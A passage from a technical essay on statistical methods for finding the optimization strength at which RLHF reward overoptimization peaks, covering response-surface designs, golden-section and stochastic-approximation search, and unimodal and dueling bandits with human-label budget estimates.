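The last row of the table follows from the same slope rule. On a quadratic, the slope at the midpoint of any two points equals the slope of the straight line between them. Since d* is the midpoint between the origin and 2d*, the slope at the peak is R(2d*)/(2d*). The origin needs no labels, so they should all go to 2d*, where the optimized model is no better than the starting model. On the worked curve this is d = 3.12, or n of about 46,000. With 1,000 labels, the measured quality there has a standard error of 0.063. Dividing by 3.12 and then by 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.04 for d*. A larger n wouldn't help, because the line from the origin would then give the slope at a point beyond the peak, and working back from there to d* requires an accurate value of β.

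This is Fackle Fornius's symmetric pair with one member supplied for free. Rewriting the formula, an approach Fedorov and Müller (1997) recommend for such problems, makes the reason easier to see. With the peak itself as a coefficient, the law becomes

R(d) = βd(2d* - d)

At d = 2d* the bracket is zero, so β has no effect on quality there and only the location of the peak matters. (Melas, Pepelyshev and Cheng (2003), in *Designs for estimating an extremal point of quadratic regression models*, extend the one-variable result to several variables.)

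Labeling at 2d* has serious defects as a practical plan, since it requires already knowing d*. Suppose the guess is 1.4, so the labels go to d = 2.8, or n of about 6,900. The true quality there is 0.224, a win rate of 55.6%. Since this is above 50%, the peak must lie beyond 1.4. Dividing 0.224 by 2.8 gives a slope of 0.08, and dividing that by 2β gives the distance from the guess to the peak. With β = 0.25, the distance is 0.16, which puts the peak at exactly 1.56. Labels at a single setting can't supply β, so it has to come from elsewhere. A rough value will do, because β = 0.2 gives a peak of 1.60 and β = 0.3 gives 1.53. The design can therefore check and correct a guess, perhaps one from synthetic runs, but it can't produce an estimate on its own.

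A design with one measurement also can't test the formula, because any curve through that point fits the data. The design with n = 6 and n = 1,024 has the same weakness, since a quadratic through the origin can always fit two points exactly. Pronzato notes the same problem in a drug experiment whose optimal plan takes eight blood samples at only four times to estimate four unknowns. The estimates are much more precise than those from eight different times, but the samples can't show whether the model is right.

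If the quadratic is wrong at the far setting, the estimated peak will be wrong too. If quality at n = 1,024 were 0.1 lower than the quadratic implies, the fitted peak would move down by about 0.12, from n = 30 to about n = 21, and additional labels would not correct this. At n = 46,000 the same discrepancy would move the peak by only about 0.06, but larger discrepancies are more likely there because a rare defect in the reward model can dominate the results. Using n = 46,000 on 1,000 prompts would also take about 2,600 GPU hours at the rate Coste and colleagues reported.

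The usual remedy is to label an extra setting and test for lack of fit, which the software described in *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm* does routinely. Moving 200 of the 1,000 labels to n = 30 loses little precision, since the standard error of d* rises to at most 0.15, but the test is weak. The difference between the measured quality at n = 30 and the value predicted from the other two settings has a standard error of 0.18. A misfit would have to be about 0.35, more than half the height of the peak, for the test to be likely to detect it.

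The assumed formula also determines where the labels go. Dette and Kiss (2008), in *Optimal experimental designs for inverse quadratic regression models*, studied a different single-peaked curve, u/(θ₀ + θ₁u + θ₂u²), which agricultural researchers have used for crop yield against fertilizer. After its peak, this curve declines towards zero and never becomes negative. Its best settings are spaced by ratios. When θ₁ = 0, the best design for establishing whether the curve comes down at all puts labels at the peak, at 4.6 times the peak's distance from the origin, and at that distance divided by 4.6. Someone who assumed the quadratic instead, and didn't know R(0), would put no labels at the peak.

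### The price of a wrong shape

Response-surface methodology protects against a wrong formula by fitting the quadratic only near the top. This protection has a cost, which we can work out. Let x be the distance from the peak, and suppose the true curve there is

R = R* - βx² + κx³

R* is the height of the peak. The cubic term makes the curve fall more steeply on one side than on the other. The experimenter labels only within a window of half-width L around the peak, putting half the labels at each edge. (A few in the middle are needed to estimate β, and the calculation ignores them.)

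Each edge gets N/2 labels, so its measured quality has variance 8/N, and the difference between the edges has variance 16/N. The estimated slope at the center is this difference divided by 2L, with variance 4/(NL²). Meanwhile the cubic term adds κL³ at one edge and subtracts it at the other, which makes the slope wrong by κL². Dividing by 2β converts both into errors in d*:

variance = 1/(β²NL²), bias = κL²/(2β)

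A wide window reduces the variance and increases the bias. The sum of the variance and the squared bias is smallest at

L = (2/(κ²N))^(1/6)

so the best window shrinks as N^(-1/6). Substituting this back, the typical error in d* is about 1.09κ^(1/3)/(βN^(1/3)). It shrinks as N^(-1/3), whereas with a correct formula it shrinks as N^(-1/2). Halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of four. Spreading the labels evenly over the window changes the constants but not these powers.

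Suppose β = 0.25 and κ = 0.05. This κ is roughly the cubic term the reinforcement learning law would have if its peak and curvature matched the worked curve's. With 1,000 labels, the best half-width is 0.96, which gives a window from n ≈ 3 to n ≈ 1,600, and the typical error is 0.16. With 10,000 labels, the best half-width is 0.66, the window runs from n ≈ 5 to n ≈ 370, and the typical error is 0.075.

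So a local fit with 1,000 labels should still cover nearly the whole range of settings anyone would normally try. The global quadratic does slightly better at this budget, even though its shape is wrong. If the curve with the cubic term also starts at zero, a quadratic fitted through the origin, n = 6 and n = 1,024 would converge to a peak at 1.64 instead of 1.56. Adding the sampling error gives a typical error of 0.15, against 0.16 for the local fit. The two are about equal at 5,000 labels, and at 10,000 the local fit has the smaller error, 0.075 against 0.087. With a stronger cubic term, the local fit would need fewer labels to overtake the quadratic. But for most human studies, fixing the value at the origin helps more than protecting against a moderately wrong shape. With a gold reward model, where scores are almost free, the local fit is the better choice.

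Another option is to add a cubic term to the fitted formula and keep the wide range of settings. Plassmann and Khanna warn that if the true curve has no cubic term, the fitted cubic has turning points that don't exist in the true curve. They also warn that leaving out a cubic term that belongs in the formula may bring the estimated squared term close to zero and hide a real turning point. They suggest statistical tests, checks for patterns in the residuals and a look at the fitted curves, but concede that no method is always reliable. With human labels, the weak lack-of-fit test above suggests that the data will rarely show whether the cubic term is needed.

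### A search over two rewards

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, come closest to applying this approach to overoptimization. Developers often combine several reward models, and each may stop being a good guide at a different score, which the researchers call its proxy point. They had GPT-2, a small early language model, write the next utterance in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the reply in the original transcript. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information.

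The researchers first used reinforcement learning to maximize each of two rewards, METEOR and intent, separately and without a KL penalty. In both cases, true quality rose and then fell. They then pooled the measurements from these runs and fitted a polynomial surface giving quality as a function of both rewards. Its highest point was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the peaks found for each reward separately. In further runs, they trained the model to reach these two scores and stay there, while otherwise remaining close to the starting model. These runs ended with higher quality than ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did the separately estimated peaks.

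The surface was a degree-10 polynomial, which in two variables can have 66 coefficients, compared with six for a response-surface quadratic. None of the runs had reached its highest point. Normally that would be a reason to distrust the estimate. The runs with shifted targets are better evidence because they tested the estimate directly, with five random seeds.

Finding the targets took ten training runs of 128,000 steps each, which with the final run makes 1.4 million steps. To save computation, the researchers also tried searching for the targets within a single run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no derivatives or formula. With two rewards, the method keeps three candidate pairs of targets, discards the worst, and usually tries a new pair on the opposite side of the other two. The researchers trained towards each new pair until the model reached the targets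 or had used an eighth of the total steps, then measured quality. A run that used all its steps trained towards at least eight pairs. The search could also consider further pairs without any training, because it reused an earlier measurement whenever a proposed pair was within 5% of a previous one. The paper reports training steps but not the total number of quality measurements.

The single run achieved strong final quality with less than a fifth of the training. The search ended at a lower local maximum of the fitted surface in one example and found the global maximum in another. The researchers note that only a small range of target pairs was feasible, so one of the starting candidates had a moderate chance of already being reasonable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, liken the approach to early stopping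 and criticize it for staying close to the starting model even where the reward model is still accurate.

The main limitation for a human study is that no people rated the outputs. Quality was the average of six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the reference text and three for the variety and length of the output. The researchers chose these metrics because they produced overoptimization with both rewards, and say the aim was not to model human preferences. The metrics take very little computation, and thousands of test utterances make them precise. Nelder-Mead needs that precision because it chooses every move by ranking the candidates. With 400 human labels per setting, the ranking of settings near the top of the worked curve would be close to random.

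## Searching for the peak without a formula

Response-surface designs get much of their precision from settings far from the peak, so they depend on the fitted formula being accurate there. A wrong formula can misplace the peak however many labels the study collects. A more cautious experimenter can assume only that the curve has a single peak. This is true of both of Gao and colleagues' laws and of the inverse quadratic that Dette and Kiss studied, so a search that assumes nothing more is valid whichever of them is correct.

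The assumption also concerns only which of two settings is better. Stretching the horizontal axis can't create or remove a peak, so there is no need to decide whether KL or its square root is the right measure of optimization strength. For the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward*, where accuracy fell while the KL stayed below 0.01, training steps could serve as the measure. The exact quality at distant settings also matters less. If quality at n = 1,024 is lower than a quadratic implies, the fitted peak moves, but a search that uses only the fact that n = 1,024 is worse than n = 30 gives the same answer. These advantages depend on human judgments producing only one peak, which is an empirical question.

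### Narrowing an interval

Kiefer (1953), in *Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum*, worked out how to find such a peak when measurements have no error. The search needs measurements at two settings, a and a higher setting b, to discard one end of the interval. If quality at a is at least as high as at b, the peak can't be above b, because the curve would then rise from a to b. If quality at b is higher, the peak can't be below a.

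Golden-section search chooses its two settings so that one of them can be reused in the next comparison. On an interval from 0 to 1, it measures at 1 - r and at r. If the peak turns out to be below r, the search continues on the interval from 0 to r, which already contains the measurement at 1 - r. That measurement can be reused if it lies a fraction r of the way along the new interval, so r² = 1 - r, which gives r = (√5 - 1)/2, or about 0.618. Each comparison removes 38% of the current interval, and each one after the first needs only one new measurement.

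On the worked curve, the search starts with the interval from n = 1 to n = 1,024, or 0 to 2.44 on the d axis. The first two settings are at d = 0.93 and d = 1.51 (n of about 5 and 25). The upper one scores higher, so the search drops everything below 0.93. It then reuses the measurement at 1.51 and adds one at 1.86 (n of about 86). The lower setting now scores higher, so the search drops everything above 1.86. Eight measurements in total would narrow the range to less than 0.1 on the d axis. This method works well with a gold reward model, whose scores are cheap and precise.

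An experimenter who fixes the number of measurements in advance can do slightly better by spacing them according to the Fibonacci numbers. Ten measurements then shrink the interval to 1/89 of its length, compared with 1/76 for golden-section search. Kiefer proved that no other method can guarantee a meaningfully shorter interval. He still recommended golden-section search when the experimenter might want to continue after seeing some results.

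### The same search with human labels

Kiefer noted that nobody had yet found the best method for measurements with errors. If raters compare the two settings directly, an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the 5% significance level requires 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/g² labels, or about 31.4/g². The table shows the search on the worked curve, assuming that every comparison is correct.

| Comparison | Settings, approximate n | Gap in log-odds | Direct labels needed | Could a wrong answer discard the peak? |
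|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 and 25 | 0.098 | 3,200 | Yes |
| Second | 25 and 86 | 0.022 | 65,700 | No |
| Third | 13 and 25 | 0.018 | 96,200 | Yes |
| Fourth | 25 and 39 | 0.0009 | 39 million | No |

The first comparison takes about 3,200 labels, which a well-funded study could afford. The second takes more than 65,000 because, as the search narrows, both settings approach the flat top of the curve and the difference in reward between them shrinks faster than the interval does.

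The choice of horizontal axis matters here too. Rescaling the axis leaves the curve single-peaked but changes which settings the search tries. A search on n itself would start with n = 392 and n = 633, both well past the peak, and would need about 22,000 labels just to rule out values above 633.

With 400 labels, the first comparison is wrong about 16% of the time. When it is wrong, the search keeps only the interval up to d = 1.51, which excludes the peak at 1.56. All later labels go to settings below n = 25, so they cannot reveal the mistake. The only hint would be that the search keeps moving towards the upper end of its interval.

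On this curve the mistake hardly matters, because the reward at n = 25 is less than 0.001 below the peak. On a quadratic, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are generally unlikely. If the peak were at d = 2 (n of about 147), losing it would lower the reward by at least 0.06, but the first gap would also be much larger, and a comparison with 400 labels would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Golden-section search is at real risk of missing the peak when the curve is nearly flat apart from a narrow peak. Comparing two settings on the flat part gives a random result, which can discard the end that contains the peak half the time.

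In the second comparison the peak lies between the two settings, so the search keeps the peak in its range whichever setting scores higher. Using 65,000 labels to find out which one does would be wasteful, but the experimenter doesn't know where the peak is, so they can't tell that the result is unimportant. Kiefer pointed out that if the two highest measurements are exactly equal, the peak must lie between them. With noisy labels, a near-tie doesn't justify that conclusion, because two settings on the same gentle slope can also look equal.

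*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), which covers finding a curve's lowest point instead of its peak, calls the step from exact to noisy search "surprisingly subtle". It gives an example of three curves that have almost the same values at four evenly spaced points, but whose lowest points lie in three different gaps between those points. It therefore takes many samples to tell which curve is the real one. The book's exact method divides the interval into three blocks, and its noisy version needs four.

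*Unimodal Bandits* (Yu and Mannor, 2011) adapts golden-section search by repeating each measurement until a wrong decision is unlikely. The method samples four settings at a time: the two ends of the interval and the two golden-section points. If the best average is at the upper end or the upper inner point, it removes the lowest part of the interval. Otherwise, it removes the highest part. Three of the four settings carry over to the next round, so the method can reuse their samples. The chance of discarding the peak is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed in each round, so it is at most 5% after five rounds at 1% each.

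This protection requires many samples. For outcomes between 0 and 1, each setting needs (4/ε²) log(8/δ) samples, where ε is the difference to resolve and δ is the permitted error probability. On the worked curve, the two inner settings of the first round have win rates of 62.5% and 64.7% over the starting model. Resolving that difference with δ = 5% takes about 39,000 labels per setting. This is more than the 3,200 direct labels because the formula covers the worst case, allows fewer errors, and assumes each setting is measured separately.

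Searching without a formula still requires assumptions about the curve's shape. Besides a single peak, Yu and Mannor assume a maximum steepness, which rules out sharp spikes, and a minimum steepness away from the peak, which rules out plateaus. The accuracy their method requires in each round depends on this minimum, so the experimenter has to know something about it beforehand. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes another noisy golden-section search, whose guarantee also requires a limit on steepness. *Blackbox optimization of unimodal functions* aims to reduce this dependence with one method that performs well under several such assumptions.

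### Climbing by estimated slopes

A year before his interval search, Kiefer published a method for noisy measurements with Jacob Wolfowitz. It never discards anything. It keeps a current guess X and moves it uphill, using quality measured a little above and a little below:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ · (Y(Xₜ + cₜ) - Y(Xₜ - cₜ)) / cₜ

Y is a noisy measurement, cₜ is the spacing and aₜ controls the step size. The steps must shrink so that the noise averages out, but their sum must be infinite so that the guess can reach the peak from any distance. The spacing normally shrinks too, because the slope estimated over a wide spacing may differ from the slope at X. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the guess converges to the peak in probability. Blum (1954), in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*, proved convergence with probability one under weaker conditions.

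How fast the guess converges depends on how smooth the curve is. Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, in *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, derive the following rates with aₜ proportional to 1/t.

| Curve | Best spacing cₜ | Typical error in the peak after t steps | Extra steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope roughly proportional to distance from the peak | t^(-1/4) | t^(-1/4) | 16 times |
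| The same, with a bounded third derivative | t^(-1/6) | t^(-1/3) | 8 times |
| Quadratic or close to it | constant | t^(-1/2) | 4 times |

A local quadratic fit achieves the middle rate when the true curve has a cubic term, so moving the settings after every measurement doesn't improve on the rate of a well-chosen window.

The worked curve suits this method unusually well because, on average, the ratio in the formula equals 1.56 - Xₜ, the exact distance left to the peak. With ten rounds of 100 labels against the starting model, a spacing of 0.85 and aₜ = 1/t, the final error is about 0.15, if the experimenter never has to probe outside the available range. The best two-setting design in the same range achieved 0.14.

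But aₜ = 1/t is right only because of the curvature in this example. With steps a tenth as large, 74% of the starting error would remain after ten rounds, even with perfect measurements. Broadie and colleagues describe a search on a very flat quadratic, without noise, that started 30 units from the peak and was still almost 29 units away after 10,000 steps. On a steeper curve, the guess bounced between the two ends of the interval for 9,960 steps before it began to converge. They propose adjusting the steps during the search, which helped considerably in their simulations. A human study with two or three rounds leaves little opportunity for this.

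### Bandits with a single peak

Yu and Mannor's work belongs to the study of multi-armed bandits. An experimenter repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown, and sees one noisy payoff each time. Here an arm is a setting and a payoff is a label. Much of the theory is about minimizing regret, the total payoff lost by not choosing the best arm every time. That is the right aim when a company is testing prices on real customers. But paid raters lose nothing by reading a bad answer, so in a labelling study only the final choice matters.

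The regret results still show how much a single peak can simplify the problem. Combes and Proutiere (2014), in *Unimodal Bandits*, proved a lower limit on regret that depends only on the peak and its immediate neighbours, so it doesn't grow with the number of settings. The regret of their method, OSUB, approaches this limit over a long enough run. At each step, OSUB finds the leader, the setting with the highest average so far, and chooses between it and its neighbours according to how good each might plausibly be. It also retests the leader regularly, which corrects an average that was high by chance. If a neighbour's average overtakes the leader's, the search moves to that neighbour.

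Unlike golden-section search, OSUB can recover from an early mistake because it never removes a setting. Combes and Proutiere found that it did much better than Yu and Mannor's method when there were few settings compared with the number of samples. They attribute this to the earlier method fixing its accuracy requirements in advance, so it can't relax them when the data are clear. For a continuous range, they found that using a grid of settings and ignoring the fact that the curve has a single peak worked better in practice.

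### Asking for a confidence level or fixing a budget

The goal of best-arm identification is to find the best setting, without regard to regret. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, distinguish two versions. In the fixed-confidence version, the experimenter chooses a permitted error probability δ, and the method collects labels until it can identify the best setting with at most that chance of error. A good method needs few labels to do this. In the fixed-budget version, the experimenter chooses the number of labels, and a good method makes the chance of error small. The method has to pick a setting when the labels run out, but it doesn't have to guarantee a particular error probability.

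Human studies usually have fixed budgets, while much of the sharpest theory concerns fixed confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any suitable fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. The conversion divides the budget into stages. The first stage runs the method with an extremely small δ. If the stage's labels run out before the method finishes, the next stage starts again with a larger δ. The procedure returns the first answer the method produces. The conversion increases the required number of labels only by logarithmic factors.

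The conversion discards labels from unfinished stages, and Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less practical for small problems. In one test with 32 arms and no single-peak assumption, their method beat two existing ones at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 samples.

For single-peaked curves, they improve on an earlier fixed-budget guarantee that depended on the smallest gap between adjacent settings anywhere on the curve. Their guarantee can be much better if the curve has a plateau far from the peak. The improvement is small on the worked curve, because the smallest gap in the table of eight settings is between n = 16 and n = 32, at the peak. The same will be true of any smooth curve with reasonably even spacing. *UB3* (2023), a method for choosing radio beams, gives a fixed-budget lower bound on the chance of error that likewise depends only on the gaps next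 to the peak.

### Why only three settings matter in the end

In *Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits*, Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues (2025) give the first fixed-confidence analysis for single-peaked curves. Their problem closely matches the search for an overoptimization peak, although they call it a theoretical curiosity.

Suppose the labels so far favor setting i. To be sure, the experimenter must rule out every other single-peaked curve whose best setting is different. The alternative that is hardest to rule out raises a neighbour of i just above i. To make a distant setting the best, an alternative curve would have to raise the settings in between as well, which would contradict more of the data. So once both neighbours are out, everything beyond them is out too. For noise with variance 1, the average number of samples is at least

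T* · log(1/(2.4δ))

where T* is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 1/gap² over the peak's two neighbours. As δ goes to zero, the best allocation gives all but a vanishing share of the samples to these three settings, however many there are in total.

Of the eight settings on the worked curve, n = 32 is the best, beating n = 16 by 0.010 and n = 64 by 0.012. A label against the starting model has a variance of about 4 in log-odds, so four times as many labels are needed as with unit variance. Solving Garivier and Kaufmann's equations for these three settings gives a T* of about 377,000. With δ = 5%, any method needs about 800,000 labels on average. The best split gives 42% of them to n = 32, 36% to n = 16 and 22% to n = 64.

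The single-peak assumption contributes little to this result. Without it, the experimenter would also have to rule out the other five settings separately, but their gaps are so much larger that they add only about 6% to the sum of 1/gap². Nearly all the difficulty is in telling the best setting apart from its two neighbours, which the assumption doesn't make any easier. The assumption should help more with hundreds of closely spaced checkpoints, where many settings have small gaps.

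### A flat curve with one spike

The three-setting result describes what happens once the permitted error is very small. At ordinary error levels, Poiani and colleagues prove a second limit. They consider K settings that all have the same quality except one, which is better by Δ. This still counts as single-peaked because their definition allows level stretches. For any δ up to 25%, every method needs an average of at least

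K/(64Δ²)

samples on at least one of the K possible positions of the spike, again with unit variance.

Labels on the flat part don't show which way the spike lies, so the method has to try all K settings. It does worst when the spike is at the setting it tries least. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to K, even if the method uses results from neighbouring settings.

The constant 64 makes the bound a weak forecast of how many labels a search will need. For 100 checkpoints and a spike of 0.1 in log-odds, the bound is only 625 human labels after allowing for their variance. A simple sweep that collects enough labels at each checkpoint for the spike to be two standard errors high would take 160,000. Reward overoptimization probably doesn't produce curves this extreme, but a training run with a long plateau and a brief good period would come close.

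### When to stop

The three-setting result suggests a simple stopping rule. For a setting i and a neighbour j, let μ̂ be the measured averages and N the numbers of samples. With unit variance, the evidence that i is better is

W(i, j) = (μ̂ᵢ - μ̂ⱼ)² / (2(1/Nᵢ + 1/Nⱼ))

if i has the higher average, and zero otherwise. This is half the squared number of standard errors between them. Each setting gets a score equal to its weaker W against its two neighbours, and the candidate is the setting with the highest score. Sampling stops when that score passes a threshold that depends on δ, K and the number of samples so far.

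The threshold has to allow for checking after every sample. With eight settings, δ = 5% and 800,000 samples, the candidate must be about 3.9 standard errors above each neighbour in the version used in the experiments, and about 6 in the version with a mathematical guarantee.

An older rule adds up the evidence from all the settings. Poiani and colleagues found that it stopped very early and gave wrong answers when its threshold didn't grow in proportion to K. After one sample per setting, the averages scatter randomly, and with many settings this scatter adds up to a large total that looks like evidence. The local rule avoids this problem by using evidence from only three settings.

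They combine it with several ways of choosing what to sample. UniTT, which needs the least computation, picks as its leader the setting that could have the highest quality on any single-peaked curve compatible with the data. It then picks the neighbour with the weakest evidence of being worse than the leader, and divides samples equally between the two. Another, U-TaS, estimates the best split of samples among three settings and follows it, but also takes some samples at every setting. Garivier and Kaufmann introduced this forced exploration because a bad early estimate can otherwise make a method stop sampling the best setting and never collect the data that would correct the error.

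Poiani and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times with δ = 1%. Their methods needed the fewest samples on curves with 10 randomly chosen qualities and on a flat curve with 11 settings and a spike of 0.4. Several general methods that are also optimal for very small δ did worse than methods that didn't use the fact that the curve has a single peak. On a random curve with 100 settings, UniTT did well, but U-TaS did worse than a method that didn't use this fact, because U-TaS took so many forced samples at obviously bad settings. On a flat curve with 101 settings, the forced samples were not wasted.

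They also swapped parts between methods. Adding the local stopping rule to an ordinary method helped only slightly. With an ordinary stopping rule, UniTT could take so many samples to finish that they left it out of their plots. The ordinary rule requires convincing evidence against every setting, but UniTT concentrates its samples on the neighbours.

These experiments were easy compared with human labelling. On the random curve with 10 settings, the best setting was ahead of its neighbours by 0.28 and 0.23, and the noise had variance 1. Finding the top of the worked curve is about 2,000 times as hard, as measured by the sum of 1/gap², adjusted for noise.

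### Labelling only near the peak

Putting all the labels near the peak is right for the final confirmation, when the experimenter already knows the region. Labels at n = 4 or n = 1,024 can't show whether n = 32 beats n = 16 unless a formula connects them. But the experimenter can't use the three-setting result to find those three settings. An experimenter who starts at n = 8 and labels only the neighbouring settings would detect the slope on the worked curve, given enough labels, but on a plateau would find no slope and might stop there.

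A search without a formula should therefore begin with a sweep of the whole range, with settings close enough together that it won't miss a plausible peak between them. Direct comparisons suit this stage. On the worked curve, about 1,500 labels give an 80% chance of showing that n = 32 beats n = 4, and about 850 give the same chance of showing that it beats n = 1,024. If the curve is single-peaked, these 2,350 labels put the peak between 4 and 1,024. Confirming that n = 32 beats n = 16 and n = 64 with the same power would take another 500,000 labels and would avoid a loss of at most 0.012 in log-odds, or 0.3 percentage points of win rate.

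## Comparing two settings directly with dueling bandits

Most of the searches so far measure each setting separately, usually against the starting model. Raters can also compare two optimized settings with each other, which makes each label much more useful near the peak. A dueling bandit is a method for choosing which two settings to compare. It shows a rater one response from each setting to the same prompt, then uses the rater's preference to choose the next pair.

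*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the standard setup, in which every pair of settings has a fixed win rate and each label is independent of the others. One setting beats another if it wins more than half of their comparisons. A setting that beats all the others is the Condorcet winner. If a single quality scale describes the raters' choices, the Condorcet winner is the peak, but the definition doesn't require such a scale.

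### What a direct comparison saves

Suppose we have N labels for estimating the gap between n = 16 and n = 32. If all of them compare the two settings directly, the odds are nearly even and the estimated gap has a variance of 4/N. Alternatively, half the labels could compare n = 16 with the starting model and the other half could compare n = 32 with it. Each estimate then has N/2 labels and a variance of about 8/N. The gap is the difference between the two estimates, so their variances add up to 16/N. For the same precision, the direct comparison needs a quarter of the labels. (At win rates near 65% over the starting model, the exact ratio is closer to 4.4.)

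The full saving applies only to a single gap. With more settings, labels against the starting model become more useful, because each setting's labels help to estimate its gap to every other setting. If N such labels are divided equally among K settings, every gap has a variance of about 8K/N. Dividing the labels equally among all pairs of settings instead, and fitting Bradley-Terry scores, gives a variance of about 4(K - 1)/N. This reduces the variance by a factor of 2K/(K - 1), which is 4 for two settings but only 2.3 for eight. To do better, an experimenter has to concentrate the labels on the gaps that matter.

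Comparing two settings directly also makes the estimate of the peak, d*, from a fitted formula more precise. Under the best-of-n law, the difference in reward between two settings a distance w apart, with their midpoint at c, is 2βw(d* - c). It is zero when the peak is halfway between them. Comparing n = 3 with n = 1,024 a thousand times gives a standard error of 0.07 for d*, half that of the best design that compares settings with the starting model over the same range. Like labelling only at 2d*, this design needs a rough value of β from elsewhere and can't test the formula.

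### Sharing responses between two values of n

With best-of-n, sharing samples between the two settings also reduces the number of labels needed. If we draw 32 responses to a prompt, best-of-16 can use the first 16 and best-of-32 can use all of them. The response with the highest proxy reward is equally likely to be in any of the 32 positions, so it is among the first 16 half the time. When it is, both settings return the same response, and the prompt needs no label.

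The remaining prompts are also more informative. Suppose best-of-32 would win a fraction 1/2 + e of comparisons if the two settings drew their responses separately. With a shared pool, its whole advantage comes from half the prompts, so it wins 1/2 + 2e of the comparisons on those. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so doubling the margin cuts the number to a quarter. Separating n = 32 from n = 16 by two standard errors takes about 150,000 labels with separate responses and about 37,000 with a shared pool.

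For m < n, the two settings return the same response with probability m/n, which multiplies the number of labels needed by (1 - m/n)². The reduction is therefore largest for neighbouring settings, which are the hardest to tell apart. For m = 32 and n = 1,024, it is only 6%.

This derivation assumes that sharing responses leaves the average advantage unchanged. That is true of average quality, and also of win rates if the chance that a rater prefers a response rises linearly with its advantage in quality, as in the main results of *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014). The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly linear for small differences but flattens for large ones, so the exact saving depends on how much individual responses differ. Checkpoints from reinforcement learning generate their own responses, so they don't get this saving.

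### Choosing pairs to find the winner

Many dueling bandit algorithms minimize regret, which isn't the aim of a labelling study. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) propose a method designed to identify the Condorcet winner with a chosen error probability δ. To show that a setting is the winner, it's enough to show that every other setting loses to at least one opponent. For each losing setting, the method therefore looks for the opponent that beats it most clearly.

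Let D(p) be the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and a fair coin. It measures how much one comparison reveals about which side is better, and for a small log-odds gap g it is about g²/8. For each losing setting m, let Dₘ be the largest value of D against any opponent that beats it. If all comparisons cost the same, the method works as follows:

1. Compare every pair once.
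2. Treat the observed win rates as true, find each losing setting's most informative opponent, and give that pair a target share of the labels proportional to 1/Dₘ.
3. If any pair has fewer than √t labels after t labels in total, label the pair with the fewest. Otherwise, label the pair furthest behind its target, then recalculate the targets.
4. For each setting, add up the evidence from the opponents that are ahead of it, counting D once per label. A large total contradicts the idea that this setting is the winner. Stop when one setting's total is below every other total by more than a threshold, which rises slowly as labels accumulate.

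The √t rule in step 3 is forced exploration, as in U-TaS. As δ approaches zero, the total cost approaches the theoretical minimum, which is proportional to the sum of 1/Dₘ over the losing settings.

On the worked curve, n = 32 is the most informative opponent for each of the other seven settings. The ideal plan uses 54% of the labels to compare it with n = 16 and 40% to compare it with n = 64. With δ = 5%, the minimum is about 290,000 labels on average, compared with the earlier minimum of 800,000 for labels against the starting model. Both figures use the confidence term log(1/(2.4δ)). The reduction is less than fourfold because, in the earlier design, each label at n = 32 could be used in the comparisons with both of its neighbours. Sharing responses reduces the minimum further, to about 78,000, which is a tenth of the original figure but still a lot of labels for a gain of 0.010 in log-odds.

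Gharat and colleagues also allow some settings to cost more than others. In one example with three options, comparisons involving the best option are expensive, so the ideal plan eliminates the worst option by comparing it only with the second best. For overoptimization, this could reduce the number of responses generated at very large n. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena votes, taking costs into account saved only 2 to 6%. Changing to a simpler stopping rule mattered more. That rule stops when one model's confidence intervals against all the others are above 50%, and it had the lowest cost on all four datasets.

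Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how many comparisons are needed to find the Condorcet winner among many options. The obvious approach, comparing the winner with every other option, takes a number of comparisons proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over the losing options, where Δ is the winner's margin above 50% against each one. They confirm that this is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, if the winner is also every other option's strongest opponent.

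When the winner isn't every other option's strongest opponent, comparisons between losing options can help a great deal. An option that nearly ties with the winner may lose heavily to a third option, and finding that third option can take far fewer comparisons than resolving the near-tie. The new method searches for such opponents while gradually eliminating the weakest candidates, though some extra comparisons for this search are provably unavoidable. But if a single quality scale describes the raters' preferences, the peak is every other setting's strongest opponent, so searching for a stronger one doesn't help. For an ordinary overoptimization curve, the new theory therefore mostly confirms that near-ties at the top take many comparisons to resolve.

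### An 80% saving in older evaluations

*Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that dueling bandits reduce the number of human labels needed. Mohankumar and Khapra tested 13 algorithms on 13 datasets of human judgments, covering translation, grammar correction, paraphrasing, summarization and turning data into text. Each dataset included between 7 and 28 systems. The baseline was uniform sampling, which chooses among all pairs of systems with equal probability. For each algorithm, they measured how many labels it needed to identify the top system in at least 190 of 200 runs.

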